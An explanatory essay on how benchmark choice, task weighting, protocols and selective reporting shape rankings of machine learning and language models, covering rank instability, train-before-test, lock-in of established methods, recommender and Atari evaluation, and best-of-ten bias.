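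The theorem applies only to rules that use rankings. Averaging the scores avoids the problem, because adding D doesn't change the other models' means, but it assumes that points on different tasks are comparable. Arrow's result also covers every possible pattern of rankings, and real rankings may be easier to combine. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting works if the models can be ordered so that each metric's ranking has a single peak and falls on both sides of it. An order from small, fast models to large, accurate ones might meet this condition. The condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics that they tested.

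### Diversity against stability

To measure how fragile real suites are, Zhang and Hardt searched for changes that should not matter but would disturb the ranking most. For suites that rank by win rate, they started with the top fifth of the models and added weaker ones. For suites that average scores, they replaced some of the correct answers in a task's test data with random ones. This pulls the models' scores on that task closer together without changing their expected order, so in effect it gives the task less weight.

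They also measured each suite's diversity, which is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and 1 if the rankings have nothing in common. These are the results for three of the suites that average scores, with the largest moves converted into places:

| Suite | Models | Diversity | Pairs of models reversed | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 9 places |
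| GLUE | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 62 places |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 85 places |

The more diverse suites were less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96 for suites that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line. With averages, a model that beats another on every task stays ahead whatever weight each task gets, but if the tasks disagree, the order depends on the weights. A suite's makers therefore can't have both varied tasks and a ranking that doesn't depend on arbitrary choices of weights.

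These numbers describe a worst case, however. The search could keep as little as 1% of a task's answers, which nearly removes the task, and many people would not call that an irrelevant change. When the search had to keep at least half of the answers, it reversed 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and the largest move was about 45 places. That is still a lot, but far below 54%. For win rates, over half of the eleven suites had a model that moved at least half of the possible distance. But seven of the eleven had only 26 models, so the top fifth was about five models and half the distance was two places.

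The Open LLM Leaderboard's diversity score of 0.82 also depends on which models Zhang and Hardt included. Over six tasks, that score implies an average Spearman correlation between tasks of only about 0.02, compared with 0.85 for SuperGLUE. But they included only the top 100 of thousands of models. A model that is weak on one task can reach the top 100 only by being strong on another, so selecting by overall score makes the tasks seem less correlated than they are across all models.

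### Near ties and specialists

A count of winners treats a lead of a hundredth of a point the same as a lead of ten points. Since many of the SuperGLUE models were variations on one design, some of the six winners may have come first by luck. Dehghani and colleagues cite evidence that about 6% of ImageNet's validation examples have wrong labels, and that correcting such errors in benchmarks changes the ranking of models with similar scores. Their counts don't account for label errors or chance.

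Near ties are a weaker explanation for VTAB, where the correlation of 0.60 reflects the order of all 32 models and some tasks conflicted with the overall ranking. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) compared how 61 language models ranked on two question-answering benchmarks, Natural Questions Open and ARC Challenge. The rankings still disagreed substantially when they plotted only statistically significant disagreements, which is direct evidence that near ties don't explain all of the disagreement.

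Another objection is that no method needs to win everywhere. Someone who wants a model for mathematics can consult a mathematics benchmark and ignore the rest, so it is useful to know that different methods win on different tasks. Dehghani and colleagues largely agree, since they argue that the right model depends on the context, but they object to naming one model the best from a single combined score.

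However, benchmarks for the same skill can also disagree, so specialisation does not solve the practical problem. Zhang and colleagues found a Kendall correlation of only 0.55 between their two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, and an average of 0.54 among nine benchmarks of language understanding. They add that no benchmark exactly matches a real application, so even a specialist cannot be sure that the ranking will carry over.

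### How far language models rank alike

The research organisation Epoch AI reports fairly strong agreement between tests of language models. In its *benchmark correlations*, the median Spearman correlation across 17 benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive for models from 2019 to 2025.

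Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, call existing rankings contradictory. They tested their 61 models on 24 benchmarks and found an average Kendall correlation of 0.52. Epoch AI's 0.73 is a Spearman correlation, which is on a different scale. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, it corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.54. Both results therefore mean that about a quarter of model pairs swap order between two typical benchmarks, and the disagreement is mostly about whether that is a little or a lot.

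How much the choice of tasks changes the winner depends partly on which models a user is choosing between. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* includes the warning that benchmarks with few results spread over a long period have higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A 2026 model will beat a 2022 model on nearly every task, which raises the correlation, but buyers rarely choose between models that far apart. Among current models, the differences are smaller and less uniform. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second, borderline significant pattern in the scores, in which some models do better at agentic tasks (multi-step work a model does by itself) and worse at vision and mathematics.

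### Training every model before the test

Some of the disagreement arises because language models differ in how well their training prepares them for a test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* argues that one family of models may seem superior to another just because its developers trained it on more material relevant to the test task. This need not involve contamination, since the material can resemble the test without containing its questions.

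Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this difference with a procedure they call train-before-test, in which they fine-tuned (further trained) every model on the same examples before each test. They used up to 50,000 training examples per benchmark and went through them five times. For each model and benchmark pair, they kept the version that did best on separate validation data, which gave them 1,464 fine-tuned models.

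Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and the average Kendall correlation went from 0.52 to 0.76. On average, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in opposite orders fell from about 24% to 12%. The average correlation between Natural Questions Open and the other benchmarks, which had been the lowest, rose from 0.23 to 0.74. The correlation between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

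The fine-tuning itself could have created the common order. To check this, the team measured each model's perplexity, or how badly it predicts ordinary text, before the fine-tuning. They used Wikipedia articles and other texts from 2025 that the models could not have seen. For base models, which have had no training in following instructions, the perplexity rankings had an average correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, so the common order seems to have existed beforehand. For models already trained to follow instructions, the correlation was only 0.51.

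The result has other limits. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a 200-fold range that probably raises agreement both before and after fine-tuning. None was as large as the leading commercial systems, some of which outsiders cannot easily fine-tune. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the team left out six on which fine-tuning gave odd results, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Most importantly, train-before-test measures what a model could do after further training. An engineer choosing a model to adapt needs to know that, but someone who uses a chatbot as it comes needs to know how it performs now. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the procedure alongside ordinary testing.

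### What remains for current models

Recent comparisons of language models still produce different winners on different benchmarks. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) uses three benchmarks to rank 21 judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stay in the top three on all of them, and ten of the 21 move by at least four places. Llama 3.3 70B falls from fifth on one benchmark to nineteenth on another, while MiniMax M2.7 rises from sixteenth to fifth.

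Near ties explain part of this. The 21 judges' agreement scores span 13.5 percentage points on MT-Bench, compared with 60.4 on JudgeBench, so a small difference on MT-Bench can move a judge several places. The benchmarks also measure different things, since MT-Bench tests agreement with human preferences and JudgeBench tests whether the judge can recognise an objectively correct answer.

Benchmarks that test the same skill can rank models differently, even when a single statistical factor explains most of the variation in scores. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found that one factor explained 95% of the variation in models' scores. Yet two benchmarks that both test vulnerability scoring ranked the same ten models with a Kendall correlation of only 0.29, and some models moved by five places. For identifying attackers, the correlation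 was 0.24. These figures are imprecise because they come from only ten models.

The cybersecurity benchmarks also had incompatible rules for extracting and scoring a model's answers, so the tasks themselves may not be the cause. Differences in prompting can have a similar effect. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares its own results, obtained without worked examples in the prompts, with HELM's, which were obtained with some. The average correlation between the two sets of results was 0.25 on four benchmarks that require an exactly worded answer, compared with 0.74 on ten others. Only three models appeared in both sets, so these figures are more an illustration than an estimate.

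On this evidence, the benchmark lottery still affects the top of the ranking a good deal, but lower positions much less. A clearly weaker model seldom wins because someone picked another benchmark, but the choice of tasks, prompts and scoring rules can decide which of the leading models of the same year comes first. This matters because papers and product announcements often rest on the claim to be first.

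### Matching the remedy to the problem

To deal with noise in the scores, Dehghani and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers specify a suitable significance test and supply several fixed splits of the data into training and test sets, because the choice of split causes more variation in scores than other sources, such as random starting values. For comparing two methods across a whole suite, they mention the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the tasks by the size of the difference between the methods' scores.

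Such a test needs enough tasks. With four, even a method that wins every time gets a p-value of 0.125, the probability of a result this one-sided in either direction if the methods were equally good. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05. With eight tasks, the lowest possible value is 0.008, though no p-value can show that the suite contains the right tasks.

The simplest remedy for task selection bias is to publish every score on every task. A reader can then ignore irrelevant tasks or apply different weights. *Reliability without Validity* recommends that anyone validating a judge model report results on at least two benchmarks, chosen to cover both human preference and objective correctness.

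Researchers can also report how a ranking changes over many subsets of tasks. The opening example has 15 subsets. By the mean, A wins seven, B wins four, C wins three, and B and C tie for first on the last. These counts describe the results better than calling A the state of the art. However, they treat every subset as equally relevant and don't measure performance on tasks that the makers of the suite left out.

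Other tools test the suite itself. *BenchBench* (2024), a software package from Social Foundations of Computation, measures a suite's diversity and its sensitivity to irrelevant changes. *Benchmark^2* (2026) proposes averaging a benchmark's Kendall correlations with others in the same field and treats values above 0.7 as high and below 0.4 as low. By that standard, Zhang and colleagues' two mathematics benchmarks had moderate agreement before fine-tuning and high agreement afterwards. However, a suite made of copies of one task would have perfect agreement, so high agreement is not always good.

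Train-before-test corrects for unequal preparation but needs training data, which many newer benchmarks lack. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) avoids the need for a training set by using one example from the benchmark and then reinforcement learning on the remaining questions. This method brings the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA substantially closer together. *Leaderboard Incentives* supports equal preparation with a proof that, under mild conditions, tuning every model before the test leads to a single stable outcome in which the models rank by their underlying quality. In the same analysis, current benchmarks have no stable outcome, so some developer can always gain by changing its strategy.

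If users' needs differ, a suite does not have to produce a single winner. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) replaces the single leaderboard with a small portfolio of rankings. One to five rankings were enough to reach its 95% coverage target, depending on a threshold in the method. The larger portfolios had separate rankings for uses such as creative writing in Portuguese and technical accuracy in Turkish.

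## How a benchmark becomes hard to avoid

Researchers can test a new method on any dataset, but reviewers and readers expect to see scores on particular ones. Dehghani and colleagues call this pressure community bias. The choice of tasks can decide which of several good methods looks best, so this pressure can also affect which methods a field develops or abandons.

### From a reviewer's request to an unwritten rule

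The pressure to use a benchmark is easiest to see in peer review, where other researchers judge whether a paper should be published. Reviewers commonly object that a paper leaves out a certain dataset, or that its method falls short of the state of the art on it. Authors come to expect these objections, so they include the familiar dataset even without a conference rule requiring it. This makes the dataset still more familiar to the next group of reviewers.

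A flawed dataset can also become compulsory this way. Papers on judging whether one sentence follows from another almost had to include results on a dataset called SNLI. Researchers later found that a program could often get the right answer from only one of the two sentences, so a good score did not require comparing them. By then every rival method had a score on SNLI, so papers could not easily leave it out.

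Know-how also builds up around the benchmark. Researchers copy the training settings of successful models, reuse their code and often start from their weights, the parameter values another team has already trained. Most follow-up papers on the Vision Transformer, an image model from 2020, began with the weights its makers released and kept to the original setup. Many research groups could not have afforded to repeat the training.

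Some of this know-how works on only one benchmark. In GLUE's RTE task, for example, a model judges whether one text follows from another, and in its STS task, a model rates how similar two sentences are. Researchers found that a model needed extra training on MultiNLI, another GLUE task, to do well on either, and this training became common practice. Specialists refer to a collection of "standard GLUE tricks". In its first paper, a new kind of model therefore has to beat models that researchers have spent years tuning. It is at a further disadvantage if its design rules out some of the tricks.

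Reviewers have a good reason to ask for comparisons with strong methods, however. Dehghani and colleagues cite a 2009 study that attributed a decade of stagnation in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, to the habit of comparing new methods with weak ones. Without comparisons with the best existing methods, a field could publish many improvements over weak ones and make no progress.

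### The lock-in argument

Put together, these observations suggest that benchmarks can lock a field into the methods it already has. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a field accepts a method depends on its scores on the canonical benchmarks, the ones that everyone expects.
2. The tasks in those benchmarks suit some kinds of method better than others.
3. The tuning that has built up around the benchmarks helps established methods more than new ones.
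4. Researchers therefore drop some methods that would have become better than the winners if they had received equal effort.

The conclusion is a claim about what would have happened in different circumstances, and it goes further than the three premises, which could all be true even if the abandoned methods were simply worse. Dehghani and colleagues pose this as a question, asking how much progress researchers could have made by investing the same time, computing power and talent in a different class of models.

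Suppose an established method scored 80 when it first appeared, and five years of tuning have raised it to 86. A new method scores 83 in its first paper. That beats the established method's first score but trails its current one by 3 points, so the new method's inventors may struggle to publish it. Nobody can tell from the published scores whether five years of tuning would raise the new method to 89 or leave it at 83.

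Dehghani and colleagues offer some evidence that a paper's acceptance depends on scores on standard benchmarks. They checked the papers on improving pretrained language models (models that learn from a large body of text before they learn a specific task) that had more than 500 citations, and all of them reported results on the GLUE benchmark. But the check covered only successful papers. It would be more informative to know how often reviewers rejected good papers for lacking a GLUE score, or how papers without one fared later.

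### GLUE and the convolutional alternative

GLUE's makers presented it as a test of general language understanding. Dehghani and colleagues classify seven of its tasks, the large majority, as matching tasks, in which a model must work out how two pieces of text relate. They argue that this format favours Transformers.

A Transformer usually receives both texts as one long input, and its attention mechanism compares every word with every other word in both texts. A convolutional model combines each word with its neighbours inside a small window, often only seven words wide, so it cannot directly compare a word in one text with a distant word in the other.

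The Transformer's advantage on such tasks may also matter less in practice than on the benchmark. A search engine that paired a query with each of a million documents would have to run the model a million times. Practical systems often process each text separately and then compare the results, which a convolutional model can do as well.

To find out whether convolutional models were a serious alternative, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?*, trained both kinds on the same web text for the same number of steps. All the models had about 230 million parameters. The team then fine-tuned them on tasks that involve a single text, with these results:

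| Dataset | Task | Transformer accuracy (%) | Best convolutional accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Detecting toxic comments | 81.16 | 81.83 |
| Wiki Toxic | Detecting toxic comments | 91.46 | 93.84 |
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 94.16 | 93.92 |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of sentences | 92.09 | 92.20 |
| Sentiment140 | Sentiment of tweets | 61.65 | 62.85 |
| TREC | Classifying questions | 93.60 | 94.20 |
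| AG News | Classifying news | 93.54 | 93.93 |

The best convolutional model beats the Transformer on six of the seven datasets, but most of the leads are small. On TREC, which has 500 test questions, the lead is three questions. The table also compares one Transformer with the best of three convolutional designs, so convolution had three chances to win. Each design on its own beats the Transformer on four datasets.

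On matching tasks, however, which require comparing two texts, the convolutional models did much worse than the Transformers. On MultiNLI, the convolutional models reached about 75% accuracy and the Transformers about 84%. On SQuAD, where a model must find the answer to a question in a passage, the convolutional models scored about 70 and the Transformers about 90 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. When Tay and colleagues added a single layer of attention between the two texts to the convolutional model, its accuracy on MultiNLI rose to about 83%.

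This is good evidence that the choice of tasks favours one design. A suite of single-text tasks would have put convolutional models slightly ahead of Transformers, but GLUE includes matching tasks, on which they score far lower. The experiment is much weaker evidence that equal effort would have made convolutional models better. Adding one layer closed most of the gap on MultiNLI, but that layer came from the Transformer, and the convolutional model still scored about a point lower. A researcher who chose the Transformer would have lost at most about 2.4 points on the tasks in the table and gained about 9 on MultiNLI and 20 on SQuAD.

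The two kinds of model had also not received quite equal effort. Tay and colleagues based their Transformer on T5, a leading model of the time, but left the main settings of the convolutional models untuned, though they expected tuning to improve the results. The convolutional models also trained faster, and their advantage grew with text length, but GLUE does not measure speed. However, Yi Tay and Mostafa Dehghani are also listed first and second on *The Benchmark Lottery*, so this experiment is not an independent check on its argument.

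In one of their results, the order of the models changed with pretraining. One convolutional design ranked last of the four models on Sentiment140 without pretraining and first with it. The test set has only a few hundred tweets, so chance may have played a part, but the pattern appeared on other datasets as well. A poor early score therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a method will do after heavy investment. This makes lock-in possible, but the result doesn't show that the field was wrong to drop any particular method.

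### Benchmarks and monoculture

The lock-in argument can also apply to a whole field over decades. Koch and Peterson (2024) used interviews, archives and publication counts to write *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research up to 2021. They argue that benchmarking helped turn the field into an "epistemic monoculture", a science that pursues a single approach, building ever larger deep learning models, and judges it by a single value, accuracy. A monoculture can be very productive, but it reduces the variety of research.

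In their account, the main pressure comes from careers. If researchers can publish in the best venues only by beating the state of the art, the safest plan is to improve the current best method slightly. A company faces a similar choice. A principal scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power was guaranteed to bring some improvement, whereas nobody could predict an intellectual breakthrough.

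Koch and Peterson estimated how many papers appeared on different machine learning methods from 1993 to 2018. The number of deep learning papers rose sharply in 2013, while the numbers for other methods stayed roughly flat. A later review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), describes support vector machines, Bayesian networks and other methods as having rapidly faded away. Their share of a fast-growing field fell quickly, but the estimates do not show researchers abandoning them in large numbers.

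The measurements a field uses also influence what its researchers try to improve. Early machine learning papers often contained a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples. These curves gave researchers a reason to design methods that could learn from little data. Tables of final accuracy later largely replaced them, and a method could then rank first even if it needed a thousand times as much data as its competitors.

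Benchmarks cannot be the whole explanation, however. Koch and Peterson date the field's organisation around benchmarking to 1987, yet several families of methods remained competitive for the next 25 years. They attribute this variety to reviewers and theorists who still cared about qualities other than accuracy, and to the lack of any method that could exploit huge amounts of data and computing power. The monoculture appeared only after graphics processors and large datasets gave neural networks an advantage that grew with scale. Investment followed, and Koch and Peterson report that Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion on AI in 2022, compared with just over $6 billion by the US government.

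*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers the same period, describes the relationship between benchmarks and large neural networks as a symbiosis. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which the networks excelled, and the networks were so hard to interpret that researchers had few other ways to judge them. This account is more plausible than the idea that benchmarks alone made neural networks dominant. It also makes the effect of benchmarks harder to measure, because each encouraged the use of the other.

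Koch and Peterson consider it unanswerable whether a scientific monoculture is better or worse at producing knowledge than a field where researchers explore freely. They list drawbacks of the monoculture in machine learning, including heavy energy use, opaque models and privacy violations in collecting huge datasets. But they suggest that the strongest argument for it is how far it has brought the field towards general AI.

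### The Matthew effect

Datasets and the institutions that make them can also accumulate fame. Koch and colleagues propose that benchmarks are subject to a Matthew effect, a term from the sociology of science for the tendency of people who are already recognized to receive more recognition.

A good score on a famous dataset brings credibility, so researchers have a reason to use that dataset even when a lesser-known one would fit their problem better. Each new paper that uses it makes the dataset and its makers better known, which may make researchers more likely to use the makers' next dataset.

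Koch and colleagues proposed this hypothesis but did not test it. It fits their finding that a large share of dataset use traces to twelve institutions, and it fits Ott and colleagues' comparison of popular and unpopular datasets. But the same pattern would appear if rich institutions made larger or better datasets. Testing the hypothesis properly would require comparing datasets of similar quality whose makers differed in reputation, or following datasets that became popular early by accident.

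### When benchmarks helped outsiders

Benchmarks have also helped neglected methods beat established ones. John Makhoul of the company BBN told Koch and Peterson that many linguists in the 1980s dismissed hidden Markov models, which recognise speech by calculating probabilities, as "dumb engineering". In 1987 Charles Wayne of DARPA organised a speech recognition contest between BBN's hidden Markov model and a Carnegie Mellon University system that relied on hand-written rules. To everyone's surprise, BBN's model won narrowly. Five more teams joined the following year, and BBN's model won decisively, settling a question that years of theoretical debate had left open.

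The 2012 ImageNet contest had an even larger effect. AlexNet's error rate was more than ten percentage points lower than its nearest rival's. Its design was close to LeNet's, from 1989, but graphics processors allowed its makers to train a much larger network, with 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000. Andrew Gordon Wilson thinks it took such a result to overcome the stigma attached to deep learning. His view suggests that benchmarks do not always protect established methods.

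Yet the history of neural networks also contains the best example of what the lock-in argument predicts: in the early 2000s, researchers neglected a method that later proved better than its rivals. Koch and Peterson attribute the neglect mainly to slow and unreliable training, which benchmarks did not cause. The example still shows that a field can underrate a method for years because the conditions for its success do not yet exist.

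Both victories came on recent benchmarks. The 1987 speech contest was the first of its kind, and the ImageNet competition was in its third year when AlexNet won, so researchers using established methods had had little time to develop tricks for those particular tests. These two cases suggest, but do not prove, that outsiders have a better chance on new benchmarks than on old ones. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, Wilson hoped that academic benchmarking would continue, "but on fresh benchmarks".

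AlexNet's supporters also gained a way around unsympathetic reviewers. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2013 as a venue dedicated to deep learning. AlexNet's exceptional score helped deep learning gain acceptance, but so did a community ready to publish and judge further work on it.

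### Faster turnover in 2025 and 2026

If outsiders do better on new tests, the short life of recent benchmarks should help them. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, came out in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score at launch was about 5% on the original 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated about 14 months after its release. MNIST, by contrast, was still in active use after two decades.

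The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected set of 43 problems, in an update that dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. The rise is therefore not an exact measure of progress on a fixed test, although the corrections probably account for only part of it. Benchmarks can also fall out of use because people lose trust in them. In February 2026 OpenAI declared that the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

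Language model developers also share fewer benchmarks than the older idea of a canonical benchmark suggests. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% (about 146) were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. A few, such as GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, were widely used.

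For these models, the first step of the lock-in process has largely changed. Baack and colleagues observe that companies now largely define the state of the art through press releases and blog posts rather than peer-reviewed papers. A company can drop or introduce a benchmark without a reviewer's approval. Academic researchers with a new method still need that approval, and they may also have to compare their method with models whose developers have highlighted different tests.

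When benchmarks are replaced quickly, researchers have less time to develop tricks that work on a single dataset, which should weaken one part of the lock-in argument. But much of an established method's advantage carries over to the next benchmark, including its code, its pretrained weights, the hardware designed to run it and the engineers who understand it. The method can therefore stay dominant after the benchmark it won on loses influence. FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, stopped being a useful test because the latest in a line of large language models solved it, not because an outsider method overtook the incumbents, as AlexNet did on ImageNet.

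Power may also move to whoever builds the next test. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a closed cycle in which the people who decide how to evaluate AI systems also build them. The cycle also includes the people who benefit from the systems' adoption. Hardt is also drawn to the claim that benchmarks give large technology companies a structural advantage, although he considers it undeniable that benchmarks have driven progress. Harder tests could strengthen this advantage. A school mathematics question is cheap to write, but a problem that no current model can solve may take a specialist weeks, and few organisations can pay for hundreds of them.

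It is less clear whether control has shifted. Cebrian and colleagues' figures on attention to language model benchmarks are consistent with a few test builders being powerful, but not with their power growing. Many benchmarks are highlighted by only one developer, which also suggests that no small group yet controls the whole supply. The 11 developers may hold the influence that matters, because they decide which of the thousands of available tests the public hears about.

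### Changing the incentives

The most direct remedy is to tell reviewers not to reject a paper just because its method falls short of the state of the art. EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, gave its reviewers this advice in 2020. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that reviewers use benchmark scores as a sanity check and a convenient way to compare a new method with several others, without requiring it to beat the best existing method immediately. This would give new approaches time to mature. But a reviewer who is unimpressed by a score can usually find another reason to reject the paper, and such guidance doesn't affect company announcements.

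*Position* (2026), a paper on the role of ideas in machine learning research, goes further and calls for the field to value a paper's idea above a marginal gain on a leaderboard, and to test the idea with experiments designed for it. That would help methods that suit none of the canonical benchmarks. But it would also give authors more freedom to design experiments that their own method is likely to pass.

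Dehghani and colleagues also recommend guidelines that limit how much effort researchers spend tuning a method's settings, so that comparisons depend less on who has the most computing power. For instance, if the inventors of a new method try 20 settings, they could also try 20 for the established rival, starting from scratch. This would come closer to the equal effort imagined in the lock-in argument, but the rival would still benefit from years of earlier design work.

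Conferences can also reward the people who make datasets. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, introduced a track for papers on datasets and benchmarks. Koch and colleagues, whose own study won a best paper award there according to AIhub, welcomed the track because researchers had received less credit for careful work on data than for new algorithms. They doubted it would be enough, since research communities already created many datasets that hardly anyone used. Wang counted thousands of evaluation papers for 2025, so a shortage of new tests is even less likely to explain why researchers reuse old ones today.

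A new test also adds little variety if it ranks models in the same order as the old ones. In *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science*, Spelda and Stritecky (2026) propose that scores on each benchmark for AI systems that assist scientists be kept hard to predict from existing evaluations. Benchmark^2 takes nearly the opposite approach, treating strong agreement with similar benchmarks as a sign of quality. Unpredictable scores can come from a new and useful task, but also from wrong answers in the benchmark or a small sample, so a benchmark maker would need to rule out noise before claiming to have added variety.

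Koch and colleagues mainly propose substantial funding for people at less wealthy institutions to create high-quality datasets, which would bring in makers with different ideas of what is worth testing. If the Matthew effect is real, though, a well-made dataset from an unknown university may still find few users. Funders could also pay for its early use, for example through a competition or a set of published baseline scores, so that later researchers have results to compare with their own.

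## What happens when researchers choose their own tests

Some fields have no canonical benchmark, so researchers choose which dataset, split and metric to use. This frees them from the pressure to follow one test, but it also lets them present a method under the conditions that suit it best. Dehghani and colleagues call this "rigging the lottery". Task selection bias in a fixed suite comes from its makers' choices, but here the method's inventor chooses the tests, often after seeing some results.

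Researchers may do this without realising it, although the name suggests cheating. Suppose a team tries its method on six datasets and wins on three. Mixed results tend to attract bad reviews, so the team reports only the three wins and decides that the other datasets didn't suit the method. Every number in the paper is correct, but readers can't tell that the method lost on three other datasets.

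### Recommender systems

A recommender system suggests items that a user may want. Researchers usually test one by hiding some of each user's past choices and checking whether the system predicts them. The Netflix Prize offered a shared test, but academic researchers have not used its data extensively since. MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and Amazon's product reviews are more popular, but they generally have no agreed metric or agreed split between training and test data.

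*Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 papers on deep learning recommenders from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. Together, the papers used more than 20 public datasets, most of which appeared in only one or two papers. Authors seldom justified their choice of metric except by noting that others had used it.

Two common metrics can rank the same recommendation methods differently. Recall is the share of a user's hidden items that appear anywhere in the list. NDCG gives more credit for items near the top. A correct item in position p adds 1/log₂(p + 1) to the total, which is then divided by the highest total possible. Suppose a user has five hidden items and each method recommends ten. Method X puts two of the five in positions 1 and 2, while method Y puts three in positions 8, 9 and 10. Y scores higher on recall, with 0.60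 against 0.40, but X scores higher on NDCG, with 0.55 against 0.31.

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found a real case when they compared Mult-VAE, a neural network, with SLIM, a linear method from 2011, on Netflix data. The number after each metric is the length of the recommendation list.

| Metric | SLIM | Mult-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG, 20 | 0.2473 | 0.2448 |
| NDCG, 50 | 0.3196 | 0.3192 |
| NDCG, 100 | 0.3745 | 0.3756 |
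| Recall, 20 | 0.2551 | 0.2626 |
| Recall, 50 | 0.3995 | 0.4138 |
| Recall, 100 | 0.5289 | 0.5476 |

Mult-VAE has higher recall at every list length, but the two methods are nearly tied on NDCG. The paper that introduced Mult-VAE reported recall at 20 and 50 and NDCG at 100, and Mult-VAE wins on all three.

How a dataset is split into training and test data can matter even more. A method called SpectralCF was supplied with a split of the MovieLens data on which its recall was 50% higher than the best simple method's. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made new random splits using the procedure in the original paper, SpectralCF did slightly worse than a program that recommends the most popular films to everyone (0.184 against 0.185 for recall at 20). Popular films dominated the supplied test set far more than they would in a random split. The team asked the SpectralCF researchers about this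 but received no explanation, so the cause is unknown and could be a simple mistake.

Researchers also choose which competing methods to test against their own and how carefully to tune those baselines. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could reproduce only seven of the 18 papers, and well-tuned simple methods often beat six of those seven. In a follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural recommenders. The researchers mainly blame weak or untuned baselines, so a common dataset alone would not have prevented the problem.

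More recent work suggests that protocols still vary. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 517 papers from 2001 to 2024 and found that the same label can refer to different experiments. "Temporal leave-one-out", for example, means withholding each user's last choice for testing. If one user's last choice was in March and another's history runs until June, the model may train on data from June and then be tested on the choice from March. A single cut-off date for all users would prevent this. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) cites evidence that random, leave-one-out and temporal splits can produce substantially different rankings.

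### Atari games

Researchers can also use the same benchmark and still not run the same test. Hundreds of papers have used the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games, to test programs that learn to play. Dehghani and colleagues list some of the differences they found in 2021, mostly among papers from the previous decade:

| Choice | Some papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
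| End of a training episode | When the game is over | When the player loses a life, in some games |
| Frame skip (how often the program chooses an action) | Default value | Another value |
| Interval between evaluations | 200,000 frames | 1,000,000 frames |
| Number of games | 49 | 57 |
| Tuning of settings | Once for the whole suite | Separately for each game |

Even with only two options each, these five choices allow 32 protocols. Researchers also summarise their results differently, and one early paper gave the average and the best run but no measure of variation. Reporting the best result favours programs that are evaluated often, since one scored every 200,000 frames has five times as many chances of a lucky high score as one scored every million.

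The games are also deterministic, so the same actions always have the same result. A program can therefore do well by memorising a sequence of moves. Researchers add randomness to discourage this, but not always in the same way.

### Publishing the best of ten

Choosing which results to publish can inflate a score even when everyone uses the same test and protocol. Suppose a company has ten variants of a chatbot, all with a true rating of 1,200, and each test has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single test gives the right rating on average. But if the company tests all ten variants and publishes only the highest score, that score will almost certainly be too high, because the chance that all ten errors are negative is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

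If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest of ten errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero. The published rating will therefore average about 1,215, while a rival that tests an equally good chatbot once can expect 1,200. The bias grows slowly with the number of variants, from 5.6 points for two to 15.4 for ten and 22.5 for fifty. If the company tests the winner again and publishes only the new score, the bias disappears.

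Real variants also differ in quality. If their true ratings also had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score among ten variants would be about 22 points above the average. Half of that lead would be real improvement and half would be luck.

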